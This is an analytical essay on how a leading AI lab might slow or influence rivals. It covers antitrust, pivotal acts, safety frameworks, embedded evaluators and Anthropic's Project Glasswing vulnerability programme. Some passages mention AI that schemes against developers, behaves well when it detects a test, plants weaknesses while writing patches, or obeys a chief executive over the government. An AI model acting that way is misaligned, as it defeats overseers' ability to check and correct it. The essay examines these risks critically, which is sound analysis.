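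The companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC chair Andrew Ferguson had opposed withdrawing the old guidelines, and Felstead hoped in March that the commission might write new ones. By September, however, Ferguson doubted the companies' sincerity (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

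These critics are right that a leader would have a commercial reason to propose a joint pause even if it had no safety concerns, because the companies at the top stay there if everyone slows down together. The safety concerns could still be valid, but companies with this incentive are poor judges of what the agreement should contain.

Some lawyers think the companies need less help with antitrust law than the companies suggest. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller argues that existing law allows several forms of joint safety work, with varying degrees of protection and oversight. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors whether a joint slowdown needs special protection, or whether ordinary principles can already distinguish genuine safety cooperation from other coordination.

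Antitrust law may not be the biggest obstacle to an agreement to stop work. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025, and later negotiated a new deal to test each other's AI. They got as far as the contracts before abandoning it, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026). Stopping work would be a much bigger commitment for a company than exchanging tests.

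### Asking the government to hold others back

A government can inspect a company's models, stop their release or cut off its supply of chips, which a rival company can't do. To get a government to use these powers on its rivals, the leader needs political influence. A company can have that influence without being ahead, although officials may take a warning more seriously if it comes from the company with the most advanced models.

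The restrictions differ in whether they also slow the leader. Export controls on chips slow Chinese companies but not American ones, and Amodei wants to keep them while seeking cooperation with China on safety. Mandatory testing would apply to Anthropic as well. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) called for mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance.

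The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* compared such rules to a drug company designing an approval process so expensive that no cheap generic drug could reach the market. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that a licensing agency would create long queues for testing and handicap the United States against China, which would not adopt the same constraints (Fortune, 2026).

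The first objection is right that a rule applying equally to everyone can still favour the leader. Required tests will cost less for a large lab that already runs them than for a small competitor. But the size of this advantage depends on the details of the rule, and making the leader wait before using its own best model would be a poor way to protect its position. Sacks's objection applies to American rules in general, and is strongest if Chinese companies would use the extra time to catch up.

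In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki argued in *Built for broad benefit* that the world should eventually have an international organisation able to coordinate action among the leading AI projects, including a slowdown when necessary. Such a body would have power over the leader as well as its rivals.

### Pivotal acts

A lab with sufficiently powerful AI might try to stop its rivals without their consent or the government's. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the term *pivotal act* for a single drastic step that prevents anyone else from building a dangerous AI. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, he argued that restraint by the first lab is not enough, because others will soon have the same ability and one of them will use it badly. He concluded that the first lab must use its lead to end the danger before that happens.

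This is the most direct answer to Gwern's question, but the lab would need AI far ahead of everyone else's. It would also have to be confident that such a powerful system was safe, at the point when it had the least time to check. An unsafe system could cause the kind of catastrophe the lab was trying to prevent.

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Andrew Critch accepts that humanity may need to change course but questions whether one actor should force the change. He had previously argued that even intending to carry out a pivotal act has harmful consequences. He suggests that many people and institutions could produce the same outcome through many smaller acts. He concedes that coordinating them takes a lot of work, but thinks this approach may be more practical than a single act and involve less extreme risks.

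Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made a related objection in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He argued that safe AI systems can reduce the danger gradually, by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the risks convincingly and taking up opportunities that a dangerous AI would otherwise exploit. In his view, no single act has to be decisive, and looking for one gives people an unrealistic picture of what AI labs should do. Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, in September 2026, according to the campaign site *OpenAI Report Card*.

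The disagreement is largely about whether ordinary measures can be enough. According to a commenter on Critch's post, Yudkowsky believes any adequate act lies outside the Overton window, the range of policies the public finds acceptable. Critch thinks acceptable steps can add up to the same result, and gave an "AI immune system" as an example. Yudkowsky replied that this example also contained steps the public would reject. If Yudkowsky is right, Critch has not yet found an acceptable alternative, but that wouldn't make a unilateral act wise or likely to succeed.

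The American nuclear monopoly is an imperfect historical comparison. It lasted four years, until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and no AI company has had a lead that long. Some people, including the mathematician John von Neumann, favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could catch up. Gwern writes that this plan might have preserved American supremacy in theory, but that the government was never going to carry it out.

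### Power in one company's hands

A company with a large enough lead to coerce its rivals could also threaten everyone else. The newsletter Planned Obsolescence describes how a company could end up in this position without planning to. People will increasingly need AI to defend themselves against AI, for example to patch software as quickly as attackers find its flaws. This works reasonably well while several companies have similar models. But if AI research speeds up enormously, a company a few months ahead could end up with systems that no rival's AI can check. People might then be forced to rely entirely on that company's AI to protect them from the same AI.

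The police and the armed forces would then depend on a single supplier. If the supplier had trained its AI to obey its chief executive over the government, the government would in effect be run by double agents. The company could also keep its best AI to itself and develop weapons that threatened the US military. All of this could happen with AI that worked as the company intended, so solving alignment would not remove the danger, and a perfectly obedient system might make it worse.

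One remedy would be to keep several companies level in capability so that each could check the others, but a close race leaves each of them less time for safety. According to the newsletter, this tension is real, and any solution will need a third party to verify what the companies do.

A good mission statement is little protection here. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern is genuine but doesn't want him to have so much power over the industry. Control of the lead may also pass from the chief executive who earned it to another. Anyone who supports a careful lab because it could force others to stop should therefore ask who could stop that lab.

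### How rivals respond

Attempts to hold rivals back may make them race harder. A company that expects to lose access to chips can stockpile them, and one that expects new rules can release its model before they take effect. A government that fears a foreign company's growing power has more reason to fund its own AI project or to steal the leader's model weights.

A lab can react quickly even to a rival that has not tried to obstruct it, as OpenAI did to Anthropic in late 2022. When OpenAI heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, Altman immediately told employees to speed up a competing product, and OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later, according to four people cited in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, blames the deep split between the two companies for a race towards ever more powerful models.

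The 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues gives a way to compare the benefit of delay with the cost of provoking a rival. There, a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4 let the leader choose a safety level of 0.5, the gap divided by the enmity. Suppose that the leader then obstructs the follower, which widens the gap to 0.3 but makes the follower more hostile:

| Follower's enmity afterwards | Leader's highest safety level |
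|---|---|
| 0.4 (no change) | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.4 |

Delaying rivals helps the leader only if it widens the lead by a larger proportion than it increases their hostility. Secrecy probably provokes rivals least, because they expect companies to protect their work. Coercion provokes them most, and a rival that learns of the plan in advance has a strong reason to act before the leader can carry it out.

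By the same formula, deals work better than obstruction in some cases. If the leader leaves the gap at 0.2 but halves the follower's enmity to 0.2, perhaps by promising it a share of the profits, the leader can take every precaution. American companies would still have to persuade a court that the deal was not an agreement to restrain trade.

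## Can a leader change how its rivals behave?

A leader that can persuade its rivals to be more careful may not need to obstruct them or pay them off. Anthropic's strategy relies on what Amodei calls the *race to the top*, in which competition for staff, customers and reputation pushes other companies to match one company's good practice.

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei gives the most detail on how hiring influences other companies. He says that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom came because of a responsible practice it was known for. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and he expects Anthropic's public analyses of risk to help outsiders oversee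 the industry.

Mowshowitz objects that if leading helps but isn't essential, as Amodei believes, a careful lab could stay slightly behind, keep much of its influence and do less to speed up the field. He argues that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards better practice, and that it could draw them into the second without leading the first. He also considers Anthropic's standard woefully inadequate. If he's right, rivals could match it and still be dangerous.

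### What the influence depends on

The race to the top combines four kinds of influence, and none of them strictly requires first place.

The simplest way for a leader to change its rivals' behaviour is to set an example they can copy. But rivals can copy any published safety method that they trust and can apply to their own models, whether or not the publisher is in the lead. A university or non-profit could therefore have the same effect, though a frontier lab can test methods on newer models. Companies also have a reason to keep their best work to themselves, because a reliable way of aligning AI would make a product more useful and sharing it would help competitors.

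Hiring probably puts pressure on rivals only if the careful lab is near the front, because many researchers want to work with the best models and plenty of computing power. OpenAI would have little reason to worry about losing researchers to a lab two years behind, but few applicants would care whether a lab was a month ahead or behind.

Amodei's evidence about hiring is hard to check because he doesn't say which practices spread this way or which companies copied them. Mowshowitz suggests that applicants may praise a practice partly to show they would fit in at Anthropic, which could lead other companies to overestimate how much recruits care about it. He still thinks the effects are usually good.

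Competition for staff should also spread cheap precautions more easily than expensive ones. Suppose that 200 people a year have offers from both Anthropic and a rival, and that each is worth $5 million more to the rival than the next-best candidate. If a precaution persuades 5% of them to choose Anthropic, the rival loses ten recruits, worth $50 million, so it gains by matching the precaution if that costs less than $50 million. But if the precaution is to hold back a model, at a cost of $1 billion, the rival would have to be losing all 200 recruits to justify matching it.

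Customers will choose the careful lab only if its products are nearly as good as the alternatives. They have a selfish reason to prefer a model that follows instructions and doesn't deceive them, but much less reason to pay for protection against a catastrophe that would affect everyone, whichever company they bought from. Some act on principle, like the users who boycotted ChatGPT over OpenAI's military deal, but Anthropic's earlier refusal had not stopped OpenAI from signing it.

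The fourth kind of influence is showing that a lab can take precautions and stay competitive. A company can defend risky behaviour by saying that it would lose the race if it took more care. If another lab takes a precaution and stays competitive, the company loses that excuse, and governments can require the precaution with less fear of crippling the industry. A lab that is far behind can't show this, because people may blame its position on the precaution. The leading lab's example is more convincing, but a lab close to the front can provide one too.

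One lab could also change opinions through research. If it showed convincingly that ordinary training methods produce AI that schemes against its developers, every other lab would have a selfish reason to check its own models. Few people might be able to judge the evidence themselves, but others could rely on a government safety institute. In both cases, the hope is that one good lab can improve the rest. This becomes less reassuring as AI grows more powerful, because eventually a single lab that ignores the example could cause a catastrophe.

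### The spread of safety frameworks

The best-known practice that may have spread from Anthropic is the *safety framework*, a published policy that ties levels of model capability to safeguards. Anthropic calls its version the Responsible Scaling Policy.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its framework |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its framework; days later, 16 companies promise to write one at a summit in Seoul |
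| February 2025 | Meta, Microsoft and Amazon publish frameworks, and xAI publishes a draft, around the deadline set in Seoul |
| August 2025 | EU law begins to require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks |
| January 2026 | A California law begins to require large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it |

Anthropic was behind or about level on capability when its two main rivals published their frameworks, so if it influenced them, it did so without a lead. When OpenAI published its framework in late 2023, its GPT-4 was more capable than Anthropic's Claude 2. By May 2024 Anthropic had roughly caught up, but OpenAI released GPT-4o four days before Google DeepMind published its framework.

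The order of events fits the race to the top, but governments were also pressing all three companies. Associated Press' *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden’s AI safeguards* (2023) reports that the White House secured voluntary safety commitments from seven American companies in July 2023, two months before Anthropic's framework. Britain then asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit that November. ARC Evals, the non-profit that later became METR, also helped Anthropic with its framework, so some of the thinking came from an organisation without a frontier model.

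Better evidence of Anthropic's influence would be a rival copying a detail that no government had asked for, or a rival's staff crediting Anthropic. Anthropic may have helped persuade OpenAI, which published its framework within three months. But the promise to governments better explains the timing of the last frameworks, because Meta and xAI had Anthropic's example for 17 months and published theirs only when the Seoul deadline arrived.

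Anthropic's example may still have affected those companies indirectly. By the time of the Seoul summit, three leading labs had shown that a company could write such a policy, which made it easier for governments to ask the others for one. California's legislators could also turn an existing practice into a legal duty. Governments might have adopted similar measures without Anthropic, though probably later.

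Some of the copies were weak. xAI missed its own May 2025 deadline for finalising its draft. Meta's first framework set thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons, but not for loss of control. Companies can also weaken their frameworks after adopting them, as Anthropic has done. In April 2025 OpenAI said that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so a careless rival could lead OpenAI to lower its standards.

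### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators is a clearer test of its influence, because rivals responded within hours. Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Tests before release also come too late for the dangers of internal use, which depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model. Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company, can examine the model, monitoring and procedures during training.

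Amodei published his first essay on pacing at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 12 September 2026. In it, he committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators and called on governments to make other companies do the same. Musk, who now runs SpaceXAI, agreed with him an hour later, Altman at 12:30 p.m. and Hassabis at 7 p.m. (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Altman called independent evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea" and added that "we will do the same" (quoted in Wheatley, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, 2026).

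Altman's wording is good evidence that Anthropic prompted his promise, but he had other reasons to make it. OpenAI's agents had caused the Hugging Face incident, and the midterm elections were about seven weeks away. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

The idea of pacing also came partly from OpenAI's own staff. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. In an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say that Wang coined the term "pacing" and that Pacing the Frontier, a petition signed by 394 OpenAI employees, made it popular. Google DeepMind has influenced its rivals too. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began discussing a shared standards body before Amodei's essay, after Hassabis made a proposal in July, according to *What AI labs' safety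 pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The companies hope to launch the body by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

Anthropic was quick to carry out its own commitment. On 15 October, it said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving METR employee-like access and was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can redact non-public information from METR's reports, as it did in the assessment of its research speed-up, but METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on the redacted evidence.

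OpenAI followed on 16 November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. METR will first look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results.

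This access is narrower than Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them.

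Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. But Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. EconoTimes reported on 4 December that researchers at Nightingale think the limits on access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding (*Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

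OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, but more than 100 researchers and others had proposed some in a September letter. OpenAI also said that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for evaluators to have the same access as a company's highly privileged employees and candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff. OpenAI's programme doesn't meet those conditions. Anthropic's redactions may fit the letter's exception for intellectual property, but only if they are temporary.

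The letter also asks that evaluators have no other significant business with the company. Mowshowitz thinks the role of Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, so it may not qualify. He adds that OpenAI presented the whole programme as meeting its commitments under a White House accord and didn't mention Altman's promise. This weakens the case that OpenAI was following Anthropic, because the accord gave it a separate reason to bring in outside evaluators.

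The fired researchers, Korbak and colleagues, describe the opposite change. They say OpenAI used to encourage its safety staff to work closely with independent groups, and that the dismissals have made their former colleagues afraid to do so. They acknowledge that other versions of events are circulating. If they are right, OpenAI was discouraging informal cooperation with outsiders shortly before it announced a formal programme.

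Other companies have promised less. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. A company could also keep its pledge without giving its auditor anything like an employee's access.

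Even a company that copied Anthropic's programme exactly could ignore what the evaluators found. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour by themselves, and that companies must also have a duty to fix what the testers find. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the findings have little influence on companies' decisions. OpenAI supports a House bill that would require frontier labs to embed outside evaluators, and a legal requirement would be harder for it to abandon than a promise on social media.

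### Are rivals catching up on safety?

If the race to the top works, rivals' safety practices should move closer to Anthropic's over time. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, in which outside experts grade the companies, is a rough check on this. In December 2024 Anthropic received a C, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a D+. A year later Anthropic and OpenAI both had a C+ and Google DeepMind had a C. Both rivals' grades rose more than Anthropic's, though the institute changed its criteria in the meantime, so small differences mean little.

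The race to the top could explain this, but so could the Seoul deadline and the new European duties, which fell in the same year. Meta and xAI still got grades in the D range. The grades predate the promises of September 2026, so they provide no evidence about embedded evaluators.

The experts graded existential safety most harshly. This category includes companies' plans for controlling AI more capable than people. No company received better than a D for it in December 2025, so a rival that matched Anthropic in every respect would also have received a D at best.

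## Can a leader protect the world before its rivals catch up?

A rival that ignores a careful lab's example will probably still build an equally capable model. Before then, the lab can make that capability less dangerous if the rival has it. For example, if the lab is the first to have an AI that finds security flaws in software, it can help people fix those flaws before anyone else's AI can exploit them. This can work even if no rival slows down or becomes more careful.

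### Karnofsky's plan for Magma

*Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis* (Karnofsky, 2022) describes what an imaginary company, Magma, should do with its lead of six months to two years. (Karnofsky is married to the president of Anthropic, which he later joined.) Magma works with an imaginary agency called the IAIA, which tracks powerful AI projects and acts against dangerous ones. The agency could be anything from a private non-profit to a body backed by a treaty. Karnofsky assumes that both organisations mean well and know this about each other.

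In the first phase, Magma is close to building very powerful AI but can't yet trust it. It puts most of its effort into alignment. It also tightens its security to stop outsiders from stealing its model weights and its own AI from exploiting weaknesses in its systems. It looks for deals with other companies, perhaps giving them shares in Magma so that they gain from its success. It also publishes evidence about whether misaligned AI is a real danger and which safety methods work.

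The second phase begins when Magma has a very powerful and reliably aligned system, but less careful developers might still deploy dangerous ones. Magma uses its AI to strengthen the world's defences by working with governments, selling products and running non-profit projects. It develops cheaper and easier alignment methods and offers them to others. It keeps raising its own capabilities so that its safe systems stay ahead of others' unsafe ones, and it helps the IAIA find and counter dangerous projects.

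A leader could therefore pause during the first phase but has to keep advancing in the second. Each advance brings new action risk, because Magma also has to align the next system.

In the third phase, the risk that anyone will deploy misaligned AI is very low. The main danger then comes from people misusing AI that does what they ask, including people who want to seize power.

Throughout, Magma has to decide what to share with whom. It could make even a careless developer safer by telling everyone about a common security hole or a training method that produces misaligned models, but giving that developer Magma's weights could be disastrous. Many cases are harder because knowledge of how to align powerful AI overlaps with knowledge of how to build it. Karnofsky suggests sharing such information privately with cautious labs, but he doesn't say how Magma would decide which labs are cautious.

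He hopes that people will use Magma's systems widely because they are safe, and that the resources this brings will help careful developers stay ahead. But he accepts that even the best safe systems may not be able to contain the harm from an unsafe one. Attack may be easier than defence, so one person with an AI-designed weapon could threaten a government. Developers could train their models to refuse requests to design weapons, but an AI researcher told him that others could probably remove the refusals fairly easily.

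If containment looks likely to fail, Karnofsky wants Magma and the IAIA to turn to governments, which could restrict AI development and enforce the restrictions with threats of cyberattack or military force. Magma would need good relationships with officials beforehand. Otherwise Magma's warning might persuade a government to deploy the most advanced AI it could before its rivals did.

As a last resort, he can imagine Magma and the agency arguing for deploying a system that might itself cause a catastrophe, because others are about to deploy something worse. He would require a strong case for this, since any developer may be biased towards thinking the world is better off if it acts first.

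### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried a version of this plan in 2026. It judged that its Mythos Preview model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that a general release would be dangerous. On 7 April it gave the model to selected defenders through Project Glasswing.

The launch partners included Apple, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Begins Project Glasswing to Hunt Software Flaws With AI*. Google, one of Anthropic's closest rivals, was also a partner. About 50 organisations had access at first. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in over 15 countries, including companies in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic chose organisations where a breach of their code would be catastrophic for others, and estimated that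 for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

*Planning for extreme AI risks* sets out a later plan for a company like Magma. One reader who commented on it doubted that an AI company could gain much of the market for software such as that used in electricity grids. Anthropic avoided this problem by giving its model to organisations that already maintain important software.

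In the first weeks, the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version. But there is no public count of how many of the 10,000 the partners have repaired. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can repair their own software without announcing it, so outsiders can't measure this part of the project.

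More information is available about open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic scans this software itself and reports flaws to the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Flaws that outside security firms checked | 6,376 |
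| Flaws that those firms confirmed | 6,009 |
| Flaws that Anthropic and the firms reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Flaws that maintainers repaired in a released update | 629 |

The reported flaws include 3,225 that Anthropic sent to maintainers without an outside check, so some may not be real. Maintainers had repaired about one in eight of the reported flaws. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower figure of 217 repairs, only 15 of them since early September. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. KIberblick explains that the lower figure covers only flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while the higher one includes every repair that maintainers have released, even if they never replied to the report.

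In May, Anthropic reported that maintainers had patched 75 of 530 serious flaws, or 14%. It expected many more patches soon because most maintainers were still within the usual 90 days for fixing a flaw before its details become public. By November the share was 12%. The backlog had clearly grown, although the two percentages aren't strictly comparable because the November figure covers flaws of all severities and includes many recent reports.

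Finding software flaws is now much faster than repairing them. Someone has to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is, write a report and design a repair that doesn't break anything else. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. When Anthropic skips the outside check, it saves time but gives maintainers more work. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's open-source scanner and confirmed only six, all of low severity.

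Companies that repaired their own code were much faster. Business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy. This suggests that patching is slowed by a shortage of people able to change the code, which a more capable model only partly relieves.

AI can write patches too, and many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview for this. But a model with hidden aims could introduce new weaknesses while repairing old ones. Karnofsky avoided this problem by assuming that Magma's AI was reliably aligned before it began work on the world's defences. Until a company has good evidence that its model is aligned, the human checks that slow the repairs also protect against the model.

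### How long the head start lasted

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 later in April, and some people thought it was as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that some of these comparisons used an earlier version of Mythos Preview, while others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. On Epoch AI's combined measure, which mostly covers the ability to exploit known flaws, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a range of three to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of it.

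*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), also reports a gap. Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second simulation, succeeding in three of ten attempts. OpenAI therefore had much, but not all, of Mythos Preview's ability within weeks.

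It is less clear that Mythos Preview was far ahead at finding flaws, which defenders needed most. In May, 21 major organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 average. However, Glasswing came with up to $100 million of free use of Anthropic's models, and Epoch AI thinks older models might have found many of the same flaws with similar spending. In curl, which other AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Its clearest advantages for defenders were that it raised fewer false alarms overall and was better at judging which flaws were serious, both of which save reviewers' time.

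Restricting access stopped offering much protection in November, when Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Kimi matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. Mythos 5 came out in June and is slightly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. Defenders therefore had at most seven to eight months from the start of Glasswing before anyone could download a similarly capable model. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi refused none of AISI's hacking tasks and that each successful attack cost about $42.

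Seven months is enough to repair one flaw. Maintainers take two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, so if they received a report in April, they could patch the flaw by early May, and users would have about six months to install the update. But if Anthropic reported a flaw in September and the maintainers needed the full 90 days, Kimi's weights would be public before they released the patch.

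The number of flaws is a bigger problem. If maintainers released all 629 repairs after Glasswing began, they repaired about 90 flaws a month. At that rate, the remaining 4,458 reported flaws would take about four years to repair. The rate may rise, and some of the reports will be wrong, but no American company has a lead anywhere near that long. Doubling the repair rate would help as much as doubling the lead.

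Users also have to install the repairs, and Anthropic's dashboard doesn't measure how many do. Paganini (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mythos Found A Bug in Rejetto HFS* that attackers are already exploiting a flaw Mythos found in the file-sharing program Rejetto HFS. But VulnCheck had found attacks on only two of the 442 published flaws that it attributes to Anthropic. Either most of the repairs came in time or most of the flaws were of little use to attackers.

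### Safety methods that rivals would adopt

A software repair protects everyone who installs it, whatever a rival lab does. A better way to align AI helps with a rival's model only if the rival uses it. Most rivals will do so only if the alignment tax is less than what they expect to gain:

alignment tax < (expected fall in the chance of catastrophe) × (cost of a catastrophe to the rival)

Suppose that each month of delay costs a rival $1 billion and that a catastrophe would cost it $15 billion. If the rival believes that a method would lower the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points, the method is worth $1.5 billion to it, so it would accept a one-month delay but not a two-month one. A rival that expected a fall of only one percentage point would accept a delay of no more than four or five days. Neither rival counts the harm to everyone else, so both may reject methods that would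 be well worth the delay for the world as a whole.

A safety method that is easy enough for other labs to adopt could greatly reduce the danger. In the earlier example of two careless labs and one careful one, the total risk was 39.2%. If one careless lab adopted a method that cut its own risk from 20% to 5%, the total would fall to about 28%. If both did, it would fall to about 14%, without the careful lab having to stop anyone.

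This is why Karnofsky wants Magma to keep making its alignment methods cheaper and easier to use after they work on its own systems. A leader whose AI can do safety research could assign thousands of copies to this work, especially if it had paused capabilities research and had spare computing power. But its staff would have to check the results, and a method that works on the leader's models may not work on a rival's. A partial improvement could also encourage the rival to deploy a riskier system, as in Stafford and colleagues' model.

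### Evidence of danger

A rival may accept a higher alignment tax if evidence convinces it that the danger is greater than it thought. If new evidence persuades the sceptical rival in the last example that the method would lower the risk by ten percentage points instead of one, it will accept a delay of up to six weeks. A leader is well placed to find such evidence, since dangerous behaviour may appear first in the most capable models.

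But a leader's warnings can look like advertising. The security expert Bruce Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). He found it odd that maintainers had patched so few of the flaws, and objected that Anthropic expected people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold the details, because attackers could use them to exploit unpatched flaws. Tests by AISI and others have since supported Anthropic's claims about exploiting flaws more strongly than its claims about finding them.

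Software flaws are also unusually easy to demonstrate, because an independent tester can run the attack and see whether it works. It is much harder to prove that a model would act against its developers given the chance, because the model may behave well whenever it detects signs of a test. A leader would need to let sceptical outsiders examine the model and look for a more innocent explanation for its behaviour.

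Even successful warnings can have effects the leader doesn't control. In June 2026 the US government used an export control directive to order the suspension of all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both models belonged to Anthropic, the company that had done most to publicise the danger of AI that can hack. Martin mentions a government order that month as a response to concern about the national security implications of such AI.

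### Tools for checking agreements

A leader could also use its AI to build tools for checking whether others are keeping an agreement to slow down. Karnofsky suggests that AI chips might have features that let outsiders monitor their use or shut them down. The parties to an agreement could give each other access to these features, much as the Treaty on Open Skies lets countries fly over each other's territory to observe military activity.

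A lead of a few months might help engineers design such chips sooner, but manufacturers would still have to produce them, and data centres would have to replace or modify the chips they already use. Rivals would also have to trust the chips. China would have good reason to suspect a hidden back door in a monitoring system designed by an American company's AI. To earn that trust, the leader would probably have to publish the full design and let its rivals test it.

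Some useful tools are much simpler, such as a *hash*, a short code calculated from a set of details. Anthropic publishes one for each flaw that it has reported or plans to report. When it later reveals the details, anyone can repeat the calculation to check that the details haven't changed. AI companies could use the same technique to commit to records of their training runs without publishing them. A hash can't show that the original record was honest or complete, so inspectors would still need to compare the record with what the company's computers had done.

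### What restricted access can't do

Announcing a new ability may encourage rivals to develop it, even if the leader gives them no technical help. Anthropic announced that Mythos, a general-purpose model, could find serious flaws in every major operating system. It also supported two new tests of how well models exploit flaws, which help outsiders track the danger but also give other developers a target. Any effect on the race is hard to detect. In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading models at hacking, down from six to 10 months through most of 2025. In December, it found that this gap had broadly held. Rivals had been closing the gap before they heard of Mythos, and that trend suggests that ordinary progress would have produced a similar model within about seven months.

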